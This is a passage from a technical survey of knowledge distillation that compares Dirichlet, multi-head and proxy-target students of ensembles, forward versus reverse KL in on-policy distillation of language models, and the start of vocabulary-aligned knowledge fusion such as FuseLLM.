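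On CIFAR-10, the Dirichlet student's error rate was 7.3%, against 6.7% for the ordinary student, perhaps because the Dirichlet student has more to learn with the same capacity. It also gave consistently higher uncertainty on unfamiliar images than the ensemble did. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the members' predictions on such images form shapes that a Dirichlet distribution can't match, such as several clusters, and that a mode-covering loss makes the student's distribution too wide. The student can still detect unfamiliar images, because detection only requires ranking images correctly by uncertainty.

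### Thousands of classes

This loss breaks down when there are many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, traced the problem to the gradient on each raw score:

α(k) × [ ψ(α(k)) − ψ(α₀) − (1/M) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(k) ]

The function ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. With 1,000 classes, a student that starts training with every α(k) equal to 1, and members that all give the right class a probability of 0.9999 and split the rest evenly, the gradient is about −7.5 on the right class and about +8.6 on each of the 999 wrong ones. The gradients on the wrong classes add up to more than 1,000 times the size of the gradient on the right one. In ordinary distillation, the gradient on the right class is about −1, and the gradients on all the others add up to about +1. Training therefore mainly fits the Dirichlet student to how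 the members divide up tiny probabilities. Ryabinin and colleagues couldn't get it to begin converging on ImageNet.

Their remedy is to fit a Dirichlet distribution to the members by formula, before training, and use it as a proxy target. Its average is the arithmetic pool, and its concentration is

β₀ = (number of classes − 1) / (2 × average KL from the pool to each member)

so members that disagree more produce a looser target. They add 1 to each parameter for stability and train the student with reverse KL between the two Dirichlet distributions, because forward KL has the same trouble with unlikely classes.

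The method trained properly with ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Single networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, the ensemble scored 79.0%, and both the ordinary student and the Dirichlet student scored about 77%. The uncertainty results were weaker. On ImageNet-O, the hardest set of unfamiliar images, the disagreement among the members gave an AUROC of 62.7. The proxy target scored 62.9, so replacing the members with a Dirichlet distribution did not lower the score. But the Dirichlet student scored only 53.2, so it hadn't learned to reproduce the proxy on images unlike those it trained on. It also did slightly worse than the ordinary student on three easier sets.

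### One head per member

The student in *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) has a small output section, or head, for each ensemble member instead of a Dirichlet output. The heads share one body, which does most of the computation. Head i trains with forward KL to member i alone, so the members' disagreement does not drop out of the loss as a constant, as it does when a student has a single output.

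Tran and colleagues distilled 50 ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into a student with 50 heads, one per network. They first fit a single head to the ensemble's average, then made 50 copies of it and trained the copies separately. The student needed 29% of the ensemble's parameters and 13% of its computation, compared with 2% of each for a single network.

| Model | Accuracy | Knowledge uncertainty on test images |
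|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 92.3% | 0.1055 |
| Ordinary student | 89.3% | not available |
| Dirichlet student | 87.3% | 0.0280 |
| Hydra | 89.9% | 0.0074 |

Hydra was the most accurate student, but its heads had only 7% of the members' disagreement. The Dirichlet student had 27%, with the lowest accuracy. Tran and colleagues present Hydra as preserving the ensemble's diversity, and it did follow the ensemble's accuracy and log-loss better than the other students as they distorted the images more. But disagreement is the most direct measure of diversity, and Hydra lost nearly all of it on the undistorted test images. The copied heads start out identical and share nearly all their computation, so they may have little room to diverge.

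Hydra has a clearer advantage when predicting a number than when predicting a class. An ordinary student outputs one bell curve, while Hydra outputs one per head and so can represent several peaks. Hydra had a lower log-loss than the ordinary student on eight of nine standard datasets.

### Inputs on which the members disagree

The students in these experiments may also have had little disagreement to learn from. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) points out that large networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so the members give nearly identical predictions on them. A student trained on the same images therefore gets few examples of disagreement, even if it has a separate head for each member.

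Nam and colleagues therefore changed the training images. For each image, they picked one member at random and gave every class a random weight between −1 and 1. They then moved the pixels a tiny step in the direction that would most increase the weighted sum of that member's probabilities. This made the other members' predictions diverge too, while random noise like that produced by cameras did not.

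The student was a BatchEnsemble, a network whose subnetworks share one large set of weights and differ only in small multiplying factors. Each subnetwork imitated one member of the ensemble. Sharing weights saves memory, but the student still has to compute one prediction per subnetwork. The table shows the results for four wide 28-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100. The last column gives the number of independently trained networks whose ensemble would match the model's log-loss.

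| Model | Accuracy | Equivalent number of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble of four | 82.5% | 4 |
| Student trained without a teacher | 80.3% | 1.4 |
| Student, ordinary images | 80.5% | 1.6 |
| Student, images with random noise | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| Student, images that make members differ | 81.9% | 3.3 |

This is good evidence that the choice of inputs limits what a student inherits, because the teachers and the student's architecture were the same in every distilled row. The last figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.8 over three runs. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy didn't improve and the equivalent number rose from 2.0 to 2.5. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, students trained on altered images were less accurate than those trained on ordinary ones (70.5% against 72.7%).

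The kind of disagreement also matters. When Nam and colleagues altered the images to make one member's answer wrong, the student's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.3%. They also compared their method with Dirichlet distillation from four members on CIFAR-10, and their student reached 94.0% while the Dirichlet student reached 92.1%. That was a single run, and their BatchEnsemble student could average four subnetworks while the Dirichlet student had one output. Four predictions per image are also very few for fitting a distribution. Malinin and colleagues had 100.

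### Text generation

The remedy for many classes matters for text because a translation model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Ryabinin and colleagues applied the remedy to ten English-to-German translation models with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, single models scored 28.8, the ensemble 30.1, the ordinary student 29.4 and the Dirichlet student 29.5.

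The larger difference was in recognizing input that the models weren't built for. The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of unfamiliar input. For the "disagreement" columns, Ryabinin and colleagues used the average KL from the pool to each member, which is closely related to knowledge uncertainty.

| Input | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Ensemble, disagreement | Ordinary student, total uncertainty | Dirichlet student, disagreement |
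|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with shuffled tokens | 83.7 | 97.4 | 79.5 | 97.1 |
| Transcripts of speech | 67.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 | 78.5 |
| German | 39.5 | 82.4 | 35.4 | 70.9 |
| French | 25.0 | 73.6 | 15.6 | 60.1 |

Total uncertainty is worse than guessing at detecting German and French input, because the models are typically less uncertain about text in the wrong language than about ordinary English. A model may copy German text into its output with great confidence. The members still disagree about this input, and the Dirichlet student reproduced much of that disagreement. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a single network can keep useful information about disagreement that an averaged student loses.

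Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, modelled the members' raw scores instead of their probabilities. For each token, their student outputs the centre μ and width σ of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The loss for a member's score z is |z − μ|/σ + ln σ, which avoids logarithms of tiny probabilities. Softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so members can have very different scores but identical predictions. Fathullah and colleagues remove these irrelevant differences by normalizing each member's scores first.

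The student translates using only the centres of its distributions, which takes about as much compute as running one model. To estimate uncertainty, it draws several sets of scores from those distributions, turns each set into probabilities and treats the results as an ensemble's predictions. Fathullah and colleagues report that their students matched the ensemble's translation quality and beat it at detecting unfamiliar input by up to about 10% in AUROC. Copying the ensemble's disagreement can't fully explain why the students beat it, so the result is better evidence that they detect unfamiliar input well than that they kept the members' disagreement.

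These students also don't preserve which member made which prediction. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* states that Dirichlet distillation assumes the members' predictions at each input are independent draws from that input's distribution. In text, each position is a separate input. If member A always writes "yes yes" and member B always writes "no no", the student can learn that the members disagree at both positions, but not that the member favouring "yes" at the first also favours it at the second. Hydra has a separate head for each member, but Ryabinin and colleagues rejected this design as too resource-intensive even for 1,000 classes.

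### Large language models

Few groups can afford to train several large language models from scratch, so recent work makes ensembles out of one model. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) built one of their two teachers by giving the 7-billion-parameter Mistral the same text-classification question in 10 to 20 differently worded prompts. They distilled the answers into an ordinary student and a Dirichlet student with the same architecture. The students matched the teacher's accuracy or came close, and the Dirichlet student ran 11 to 36 times faster than the teacher.

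All models learned from Amazon reviews, and the researchers then showed them unfamiliar text such as YouTube comments.

| Model, on YouTube comments | Total uncertainty | Data | Knowledge | AUROC from total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Dirichlet student | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

The student was better than its teacher at recognizing the comments as unfamiliar, but knowledge uncertainty made up only a twentieth of its total uncertainty, compared with about a third of the teacher's. Nemani and colleagues attribute the better recognition to side effects of the Dirichlet output and early stopping, since a perfect copy couldn't have beaten its teacher.

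In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trained six students instead of one to keep the ensemble's disagreement. The ensemble was three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with random noise added to the weights. The students, with 3 billion parameters each, were trained on the ensemble's answers to school mathematics problems. To estimate the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty, the researchers used the students' disagreement together with the gap between the students' average and the teacher's.

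| Students | Error of the estimate | Rank correlation with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.878 |
| Different starting noise, same data | 0.317 | 0.916 |
| Different starting noise, separate data | 0.314 | 0.918 |
| Same start, separate data | 0.204 | 0.917 |

When all the students trained on the same data, they converged on the teacher's average and their disagreement nearly vanished. Park and colleagues conclude that separate data preserves the disagreement. But the students in the third row also had separate data and did no better than those without it. All three kinds of trained student ranked tokens equally well, so the best students' advantage was only in the size of their uncertainty estimates. That advantage made no practical difference to catching wrong answers, where the best students scored an AUROC of 0.784 and untrained ones 0.785.

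### Does a Dirichlet student's uncertainty reflect a lack of knowledge?

Many researchers train Dirichlet networks directly on true labels, with no ensemble, and read off a knowledge uncertainty. This approach is called evidential deep learning. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that for a wide class of its losses, the best possible network outputs a distribution that doesn't depend on how much data it has seen. With the usual settings, their formula reduces to

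α(k) = 1 + ν × (true probability of class k)

where ν is a constant that the researcher chooses. If two classes are equally likely and ν is 10, the parameters are (6, 6) and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.04. It would still be 0.04 after unlimited data, when there is nothing left to learn. Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks are in effect detectors of unfamiliar input, and that they can do well at this in spite of their poor uncertainty estimates.

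A student of an ensemble instead learns from the members' actual predictions, so its target distribution narrows if more data makes the members agree. Shen and colleagues recommend this kind of distillation as the fix. They train several models on random resamplings of the dataset and distil them into one Dirichlet network. They report better results than existing evidential methods, though training takes more computation.

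Their point about detection still applies to distilled students. Nemani and colleagues' student detected unfamiliar text better than its teacher did, but its mix of uncertainties was quite different, so we can't conclude from a high detection score that a student has inherited the disagreement among its teacher's members. Tran and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the disagreement itself, and the students they tested did poorly.

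### Would a larger single model do as well?

Abe and colleagues argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) that a larger single model can match an ensemble, including in its uncertainty on unfamiliar data. If they are right, there is less reason to preserve the members' disagreement, because a larger network's ordinary probabilities would work as well.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested a related claim on language models of many sizes. They split a member's avoidable loss into the part that pooling the members removes and the part that the pool still has. With geometric pooling, the first part equals the average KL from the pool to each member. The second part includes every error the members share. Shared errors don't show up as disagreement, so a student that copied the disagreement perfectly would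 still be confidently wrong wherever all its teachers were.

Disagreement and the pool's remaining loss both shrink as models grow, but at different rates. In the publicly released model families studied, making the models ten times larger cut disagreement by roughly 24% to 37%. In Pythia, one of these families, it cut disagreement by 27% and the pool's remaining loss by 48%. Disagreement therefore makes up a growing share of the models' loss. At larger sizes, disagreement was also a better indicator than a single model's entropy of which contexts the model predicted badly, which is direct evidence against the view that a single model's probabilities are enough.

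Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than a single model with the same total number of parameters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles will overtake single models, but mostly at sizes beyond those they tested. They cite 2026 work by Kim and colleagues in which ensembles did beat larger models when training reused a limited dataset many times. Forcing members to disagree more didn't help, because it made the individual members worse by about as much as it increased the gain from pooling them.

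Their results also cast doubt on ensembles made from one model. Small language models that shared the first half of their training and then continued separately disagreed about 63% less than models trained separately from the start. Fine-tuning only small add-on weights reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The teachers in the two studies of large language models were one network with different prompts or added noise, so they probably disagreed much less than separately trained models would.

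Specialists have the opposite problem. If a mathematics specialist gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a coding specialist gives it 0.1, their knowledge uncertainty is 0.368, the same as for the two members that disagreed about the cat. But the mathematics specialist has the right answer, and a student that learned to be unsure here would lose it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the related point that when members differ in ability, a pool that beats the average member may still do worse than the best one.

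## Language-model experiments: spreading over a teacher's options or concentrating on a few

A teacher model often assigns high probability to several continuations of a text, such as three different first steps in a proof. The direction of the KL divergence strongly influences whether the student learns to produce all three or settles on one. Most of the recent measurements come from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

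### How on-policy distillation works

Older methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote. In service the student writes its own text, and after a mistake it has to continue from a situation that it never met in training, so errors can build up. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own writing instead. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe a procedure that repeats four steps:

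1. The student writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes, at every position, the probability it would have given to the token that the student chose.
3. Each token receives a reward, log t − log s, where t and s are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token.
4. A training step makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, with a limit on how far one step can move the student.

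If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is −1.61. If the student gives it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is 0.69. Jin and colleagues cite 2025 results in which this method matched reinforcement learning on mathematics tests with a tenth of the computation.

The average reward over the student's own tokens is the negative of the reverse KL, so maximizing the reward minimizes reverse KL. This is one reason on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL. The teacher's probability for the one token the student chose is enough for an unbiased estimate, so the teacher doesn't have to supply probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens, so estimating it the same way requires text the teacher wrote.

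Another reason comes from measuring KL over whole answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over the student's answers gives the token-level reverse KL on student-written text. Averaging the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's over the teacher's answers gives the token-level forward KL on teacher-written text.

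Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* that neither pairing is necessary. A program that computes KL over the whole vocabulary can use either direction on either text, which gives four methods.

| Who writes the text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Ordinary training on the teacher's text, with soft labels | Similar to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of another agent's actions |
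| Student | Similar to DAgger, an imitation method in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action | Standard on-policy distillation |

On-policy distillation of language models dates from 2023. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong, Wei and Huang trained students with reverse KL on text the students wrote. According to *KDFP* (2026), they argued that forward KL leads to varied but sometimes nonsensical responses, and reverse KL to accurate but less varied ones. *MiniLLM* also accounted for how changing an early token affects the text after it, an effect that most later implementations ignore.

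Agarwal and colleagues' generalized knowledge distillation, or GKD, made both choices adjustable. One setting fixes the share of the text that the student writes. Another, β, selects a point between the two KLs. As Kim and Baek (2026) explain in *Explain in Your Own Words*, GKD compares each model with a blend of the two, m = βt + (1 − β)s:

Loss = β KL(t‖m) + (1 − β) KL(s‖m)

Apart from its scale, the gradient approaches that of forward KL as β goes to 0 and that of reverse KL as β goes to 1. Jin and colleagues ran GKD with forward KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 64.5% when the student wrote half of the training text and 67.2% when it wrote all of it.

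### Which direction gives more accurate students?

Whether a student does better by spreading over the teacher's options (forward KL) or concentrating on a few (reverse KL) depends on the task and the measure. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict ordinary web text. They distilled a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters into a student with 546 million and measured the student's cross-entropy on real text, where lower is better. The result was 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, roughly the difference between choosing among 11 equally likely tokens and choosing among 15.

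Cross-entropy on real text favours students trained with forward KL, however, because it equals the forward KL from the distribution of real text to the student, plus a constant. A student that gives almost no probability to an unusual but possible word has a high loss whenever that word appears, even if the text it generates is good.

Reverse KL tends to do better on instruction-following tests. Luong and colleagues trained small students on fixed text rather than text the students had generated, and scored their answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The table shows averages over five sets of instructions.

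| Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.12 billion | 16.66 | 19.34 | 22.99 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.34 billion | 19.55 | 20.51 | 22.99 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 1.3 billion | 20.91 | 21.07 | 24.78 |

The advantage of reverse KL is large only for the smallest student. It may also depend on the temperature, which most comparisons leave at 1. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong and Chen, 2026) finds that forward KL consistently beats reverse KL on instruction-following tests at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature gives unlikely tokens more influence on forward KL but mostly just rescales the gradient of reverse KL. Busbridge and colleagues found a temperature of 1 best for pretraining, so raising it may not help at every stage of training.

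Two studies of reasoning reached opposite results. Zhao and colleagues distilled Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 points over forward KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into one with 1 billion on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% accuracy at both learning rates, regardless of who wrote the text, while reverse KL gave 35% to 72%.

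The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could explain much of this. Zhao and colleagues used a rate 20 to 100 times lower than those in the other study. Large steps are riskier with reverse KL because its gradient on a raw score can become very large when the student gives substantial probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none, whereas the gradient of forward KL always lies between −1 and 1. In a test by Piskorz and colleagues on longer mathematics problems, on-policy reverse KL at the lower of their learning rates gave the best score. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' result, though the test had only one run per method.

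Piskorz and colleagues found that student-written text gave no consistent benefit on the kind of question used in training, but it raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points on a harder version of the arithmetic task under both directions of KL.

### Reverse KL reduces variety

There is much more agreement about variety. In Luong and colleagues' experiments, students trained with reverse KL were more confident than the teacher, with an average confidence of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for students trained with forward KL. The share of distinct two-word sequences in their writing was also lower, at 0.600 against 0.755. A second measure of variety, which compares a model's answers with one another, showed almost no difference, so the size of the loss depends on the measure.

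Luong and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the gradient. Write s and t for the student's and teacher's probabilities for the correct token, and s′ and t′ for their probabilities over all the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The reverse KL gradient on the student's raw score for the correct token is

s(1 − s) × [ log( s(1 − t) / ( t(1 − s) ) ) − KL(s′‖t′) ]

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the student gives them (0.6, 0.36, 0.04). The student already matches the teacher on the first token, so the log of the ratio between their probabilities for it is zero. But their probabilities for the other tokens differ, so under reverse KL the gradient on the first token's score is −0.09 and training pushes that score up. Under forward KL the gradient on that score is zero.

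Their remedy changes the loss so that disagreement about the other tokens no longer affects the correct one. It raised the smallest student's average score from 19.34 to 20.83 but increased the share of distinct two-word sequences only from 0.601 to 0.622, so most of the lost variety must have another cause.

Students trained by on-policy distillation have low entropy because of reverse KL, not because they train on text they wrote themselves. Zucchet and Linderman separated the two effects by distilling Qwen3 models of several sizes into a 0.6-billion-parameter student, using each direction of KL with and without student-written text. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Training on student-written text raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half as much as the direction of KL changed it.

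They also tested their theorem that training with forward KL leaves the student with more entropy than the teacher, by an amount equal to the remaining KL divergence. Ordinary pretraining minimizes forward KL with the training text as teacher, so the theorem predicts that a fully trained model's entropy equals its loss. This held closely for the OLMo 2 models on the data each had last trained on. These models therefore err by giving some probability to text that doesn't occur, rather than by being overconfident.

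Lower entropy is a practical disadvantage when a model gets several attempts at a problem. Researchers report Avg@k, the average accuracy over k attempts, and Pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one student has a 40% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, while another solves half of the problems every time and the rest never. The second student has a higher Avg@8 (50% against 40%) but a much lower Pass@8 (50% against about 98%).

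Zhao and colleagues found a mild version of this. Reverse KL improved Avg@k but only matched forward KL on Pass@k when they trained on the first 128 tokens of each answer, and fell behind when they trained on up to 4,096. With the longer texts, the reverse-KL student's entropy came close to zero, and its answers often ran towards the length limit. Piskorz and colleagues likewise found that, among students with the same accuracy on one attempt, those trained with forward KL gained more from ten attempts.

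Low entropy can also harm later training. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that the student writes, so it has little to select from if the student always writes nearly the same thing. Zhao and colleagues' strongest student, trained with on-policy reverse KL, fell from about 45% to about 36% on MATH500 during reinforcement learning, while the forward KL version rose from about 40% to about 45%. Piskorz and colleagues saw a similar collapse after reverse KL at their lower learning rate, but one group of reverse KL students, trained on teacher-written text at the higher rate, was among their best after reinforcement learning.

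Reverse KL reduces the student's variety most in self-distillation, where the teacher is the student itself with extra information, such as feedback on its answer. The extra information makes the teacher less varied, reverse KL makes the student less varied still, and the next teacher is built from that student. Zucchet and Linderman saw entropy collapse in this setting with a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions. Using a blend halfway between forward and reverse KL, or a teacher that changed more slowly, prevented it.

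Concentrating on a few options can also keep a student from picking up a teacher's habits. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and trained students on its predictions. Three of the four combinations of training text and KL direction produced students that wrote almost entirely in Spanish, while on-policy reverse KL mostly left the student writing in English. They suggest, but haven't tested, that once the student has begun in English, the teacher also assigns substantial probability to English continuations, and reverse KL lets the student match those without learning the Spanish alternatives.

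### Adding forward KL at selected tokens

Combining the two losses may give a student both the accuracy of reverse KL and the variety of forward KL. Zhao and colleagues found that a mixture with a large share of forward KL prevented the collapse on long texts with little or no loss of accuracy. Another of their methods starts training on short stretches of text and lengthens them only while the student's entropy stays above a threshold. Compared with training on 4,096 tokens throughout, it raised Avg@k by 3.6 points and made answers about a third as long. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* uses reverse KL alone but weights its two terms separately, so that a larger weight on the student's entropy makes the student spread its probability more widely.

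Other methods keep reverse KL at every token and add forward KL at some of them. Jin and colleagues choose these tokens by the teacher's uncertainty. In mathematics, where the teacher is unsure, several approaches would often work. They found that entropy was at least 1 at 18.5% of tokens for an 8-billion-parameter teacher and at 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with standard on-policy distillation.

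A small simulation suggested why. A student with access to only ten of 80 tokens at a time learned from reverse KL rewards. When the teacher was confident, the student's most probable token changed about 7 times during training. When the teacher spread its probability more widely, it changed about 84 times, and the student's set of ten never stabilised.

Their method therefore adds forward KL, computed over the teacher's 16 likeliest tokens, wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which affects 15% to 20% of tokens. The table gives the average gain over standard on-policy distillation, in percentage points, on six sets of mathematics problems.

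| Student's parameters | Gain in Avg@8 | Gain in Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| 4 billion | 1.80 | 5.05 |

Pass@8 gained more than Avg@8 in each case, as one would expect if the method restores variety. Rewarding the student for high entropy produced about the same entropy as the method but lower scores, for example 66.9% against 68.7% on MATH500 for the 1.7-billion-parameter student. The gain seems to depend on the teacher's particular alternatives, not just on more randomness.

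Peng, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models*, object that the teacher's uncertainty is a poor guide to where the student needs help, because the student may already be unsure in the same way. They instead look for disagreement between the two models, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is GKD's loss with β at one half, and also the knowledge uncertainty of an ensemble of the teacher and the student.

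One experiment compared the two guides by having the student write answers to 40 competition problems while the teacher took over at selected tokens. When disagreement determined the selection, the teacher needed to write only 9.2% of the tokens for accuracy to reach 60.3%, close to the teacher's own 60.6%. Accuracy was 50.0% when the student's entropy determined the selection and 37.2% when the teacher's entropy did.

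Among positions with high disagreement, the share where the teacher gave a token at least 0.8 more probability than the student did rose from 3.83% before training to 4.48% after standard on-policy distillation, although smaller gaps became rarer. This rise is expected because the reverse KL gradient almost vanishes for a token to which the student gives very little probability. Adding forward KL at the 20% of positions with the most disagreement reduced the share to 2.79%.

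The gains in accuracy were modest. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, average accuracy was 31.57% with standard on-policy distillation, 32.07% with Jin and colleagues' method and 33.41% with selection by disagreement. For a student with 4 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 44.64%, 44.48% and 45.23%. Some of the test sets are small, so differences of half a point could easily be due to chance.

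Kim and Baek also select tokens, but they put the most weight on tokens where the student is unsure and the teacher is confident, and they deliberately lower the student's entropy at important tokens. They too report large improvements in reasoning. This needn't contradict Jin and colleagues, because a student can lose uncertainty that the teacher doesn't share without losing options to which the teacher gives probability.

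### Does the difference disappear with enough training?

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, dispute the usual account that reverse KL is mode-seeking in language models. They argue that the example of a bell curve fitted to two humps doesn't carry over to these models, and they report that forward and reverse KL both reach their shared optimum, an exact copy of the teacher, after enough epochs.

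Wu and colleagues accept that people seldom train language models for that long, so the early stages matter. In a 2025 version of their paper, they say that reverse KL first fits the tail of the teacher's distribution (the unlikely tokens), while forward KL first fits the head (the likely ones). This seems to contradict Luong and colleagues, who describe reverse KL as concentrating on the likeliest tokens.

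An example shows how both can be right. Suppose the teacher gives four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and an untrained student gives each 0.25. Under forward KL, the largest gradient is −0.45, on the likeliest token, so training begins mainly by raising that token's probability. Under reverse KL, the largest is 0.59, on the least likely token, so training begins mainly by lowering that token's probability. The probability that reverse KL removes from the tail ends up on the likelier tokens.

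Luong and colleagues reply that real students are too small to copy the teacher exactly, so more training wouldn't close the gap. In their simulation with 1,000 possible tokens, the two losses reached similar solutions after 300 epochs. With 50,000 tokens, a realistic vocabulary, reverse KL was clearly ahead at that point. This shows that a large vocabulary slows forward KL down, but not that the student lacked capacity, since it might have caught up with more training. The table above is better evidence for their view, because reverse KL's advantage shrinks from 2.68 points to 0.16 as the student gets larger.

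Zucchet and Linderman's toy model supports part of each position, because the two losses produced the same student when there were few contexts to fit but not when there were many.

Wu and colleagues' mathematical point is therefore correct, but the claim that mode-seeking doesn't appear in practice is hard to maintain. Luong and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Zucchet and Linderman all measured more concentrated students under reverse KL at training lengths used in practice. Wu and colleagues' method, which shifts weight between the two losses during training, outperformed the other methods in their tests, but in Luong and colleagues' comparison it scored below both plain losses for the two GPT-2 students and about level with them for the OPT student.

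### From one teacher to several

All of these experiments used a single teacher, so they don't test ensembles directly. Their results should still apply if the student learns from a single distribution that merges the teachers' probabilities. A student trained with forward KL would then tend to keep the options that different teachers favour, while one trained with reverse KL would tend to drop some of them.

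If the program instead adds up a separate loss for each teacher, forward and reverse KL no longer share an optimum. Forward KL leads to the arithmetic pool and reverse KL to the geometric pool, so longer training would make the two students more different wherever the teachers conflict.

Methods that select tokens may also need changes. Suppose two teachers each give 0.9 to a different one of two tokens. Their arithmetic pool gives each token 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69, which is below Jin and colleagues' threshold of 0.8. Their method would add no forward KL in this case, even though the teachers strongly disagree. Selecting by disagreement between the student and the pool would probably catch it. A student that gives 0.98 to one of the tokens has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.18 from the pool, three times the level that Peng and colleagues treat as high.

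A student that concentrates on fewer tokens could still be following several teachers, taking teacher A's preferred token at one point and teacher B's at the next. The value of variety may also differ between one teacher and several. One good teacher's alternatives are mostly different routes to a right answer, so losing them lowers Pass@k. But when specialists disagree, one of the options may be wrong, and dropping it would be an improvement.

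The Spanish experiment also raises the possibility that, if two teachers write in different styles and the student has a third, on-policy reverse KL might leave the student with its own style, because both teachers score text that the student has already begun in that style.

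## Fusion experiments: combining language models built differently

A student can learn the average of several teachers only if the teachers' probabilities refer to the same tokens. Teachers from different developers rarely meet this condition because each developer chooses its own vocabulary, the list of tokens a model can read and write. Two models can therefore split the same sentence in different places. A model's predictions for a text form a table with one row per position and one column per token in its vocabulary. Models with different vocabularies produce tables with different rows and columns, so neither arithmetic nor geometric pooling can combine them directly.

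Knowledge fusion is a form of distillation that works around this obstacle. The target model usually starts as a copy of one of the source models and keeps its size, so researchers hope it will outperform every source, whereas an ordinary student only has to come close to a larger teacher.

### Lining up two vocabularies

Suppose model A has "works" and "worked" as single tokens, while model B builds them from "work", "s" and "ed". After "It", model A gives "works" a probability of 0.30 and "worked" 0.10, and it gives no probability to any other word beginning with "work". To make the same predictions, model B must give "work" a probability of 0.40 after "It", and then give "s" 0.75 and "ed" 0.25 after "work".

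Fusion methods approximate this conversion. *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) matches the rows with an algorithm that finds the smallest set of edits that turns one token sequence into the other, which here pairs "works" with "work". It then matches each column to the token with the closest spelling in the other vocabulary, so the 0.30 for "works" becomes 0.30 for "work". The result is only roughly correct, because the right value is 0.40 and model A has no row for the position after "work".

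An earlier method used the source model's probabilities only where the tokens at a position were identical, and trained on the actual next token alone everywhere else. Matching tokens by spelling raised the student's score on a set of reasoning tasks only from 41.57% to 41.75%, so the stricter method did nearly as well with these models.

### FuseLLM

The method of Wan and colleagues, FuseLLM, used three models with 7 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama-2, OpenLLaMA (an open reproduction of the original LLaMA) and MPT, from the company MosaicML. The target started as a copy of Llama-2, generally the strongest of the three. Training repeated four steps:

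1. Each source reads a text and computes its table of probabilities.
2. The program aligns the tables with the target's vocabulary.
3. It keeps the one table that gave the actual text the highest probability.
4. A training step adjusts the target to lower this loss:

Loss = 0.9 × (loss on the actual text) + 0.1 × (loss against the chosen table)

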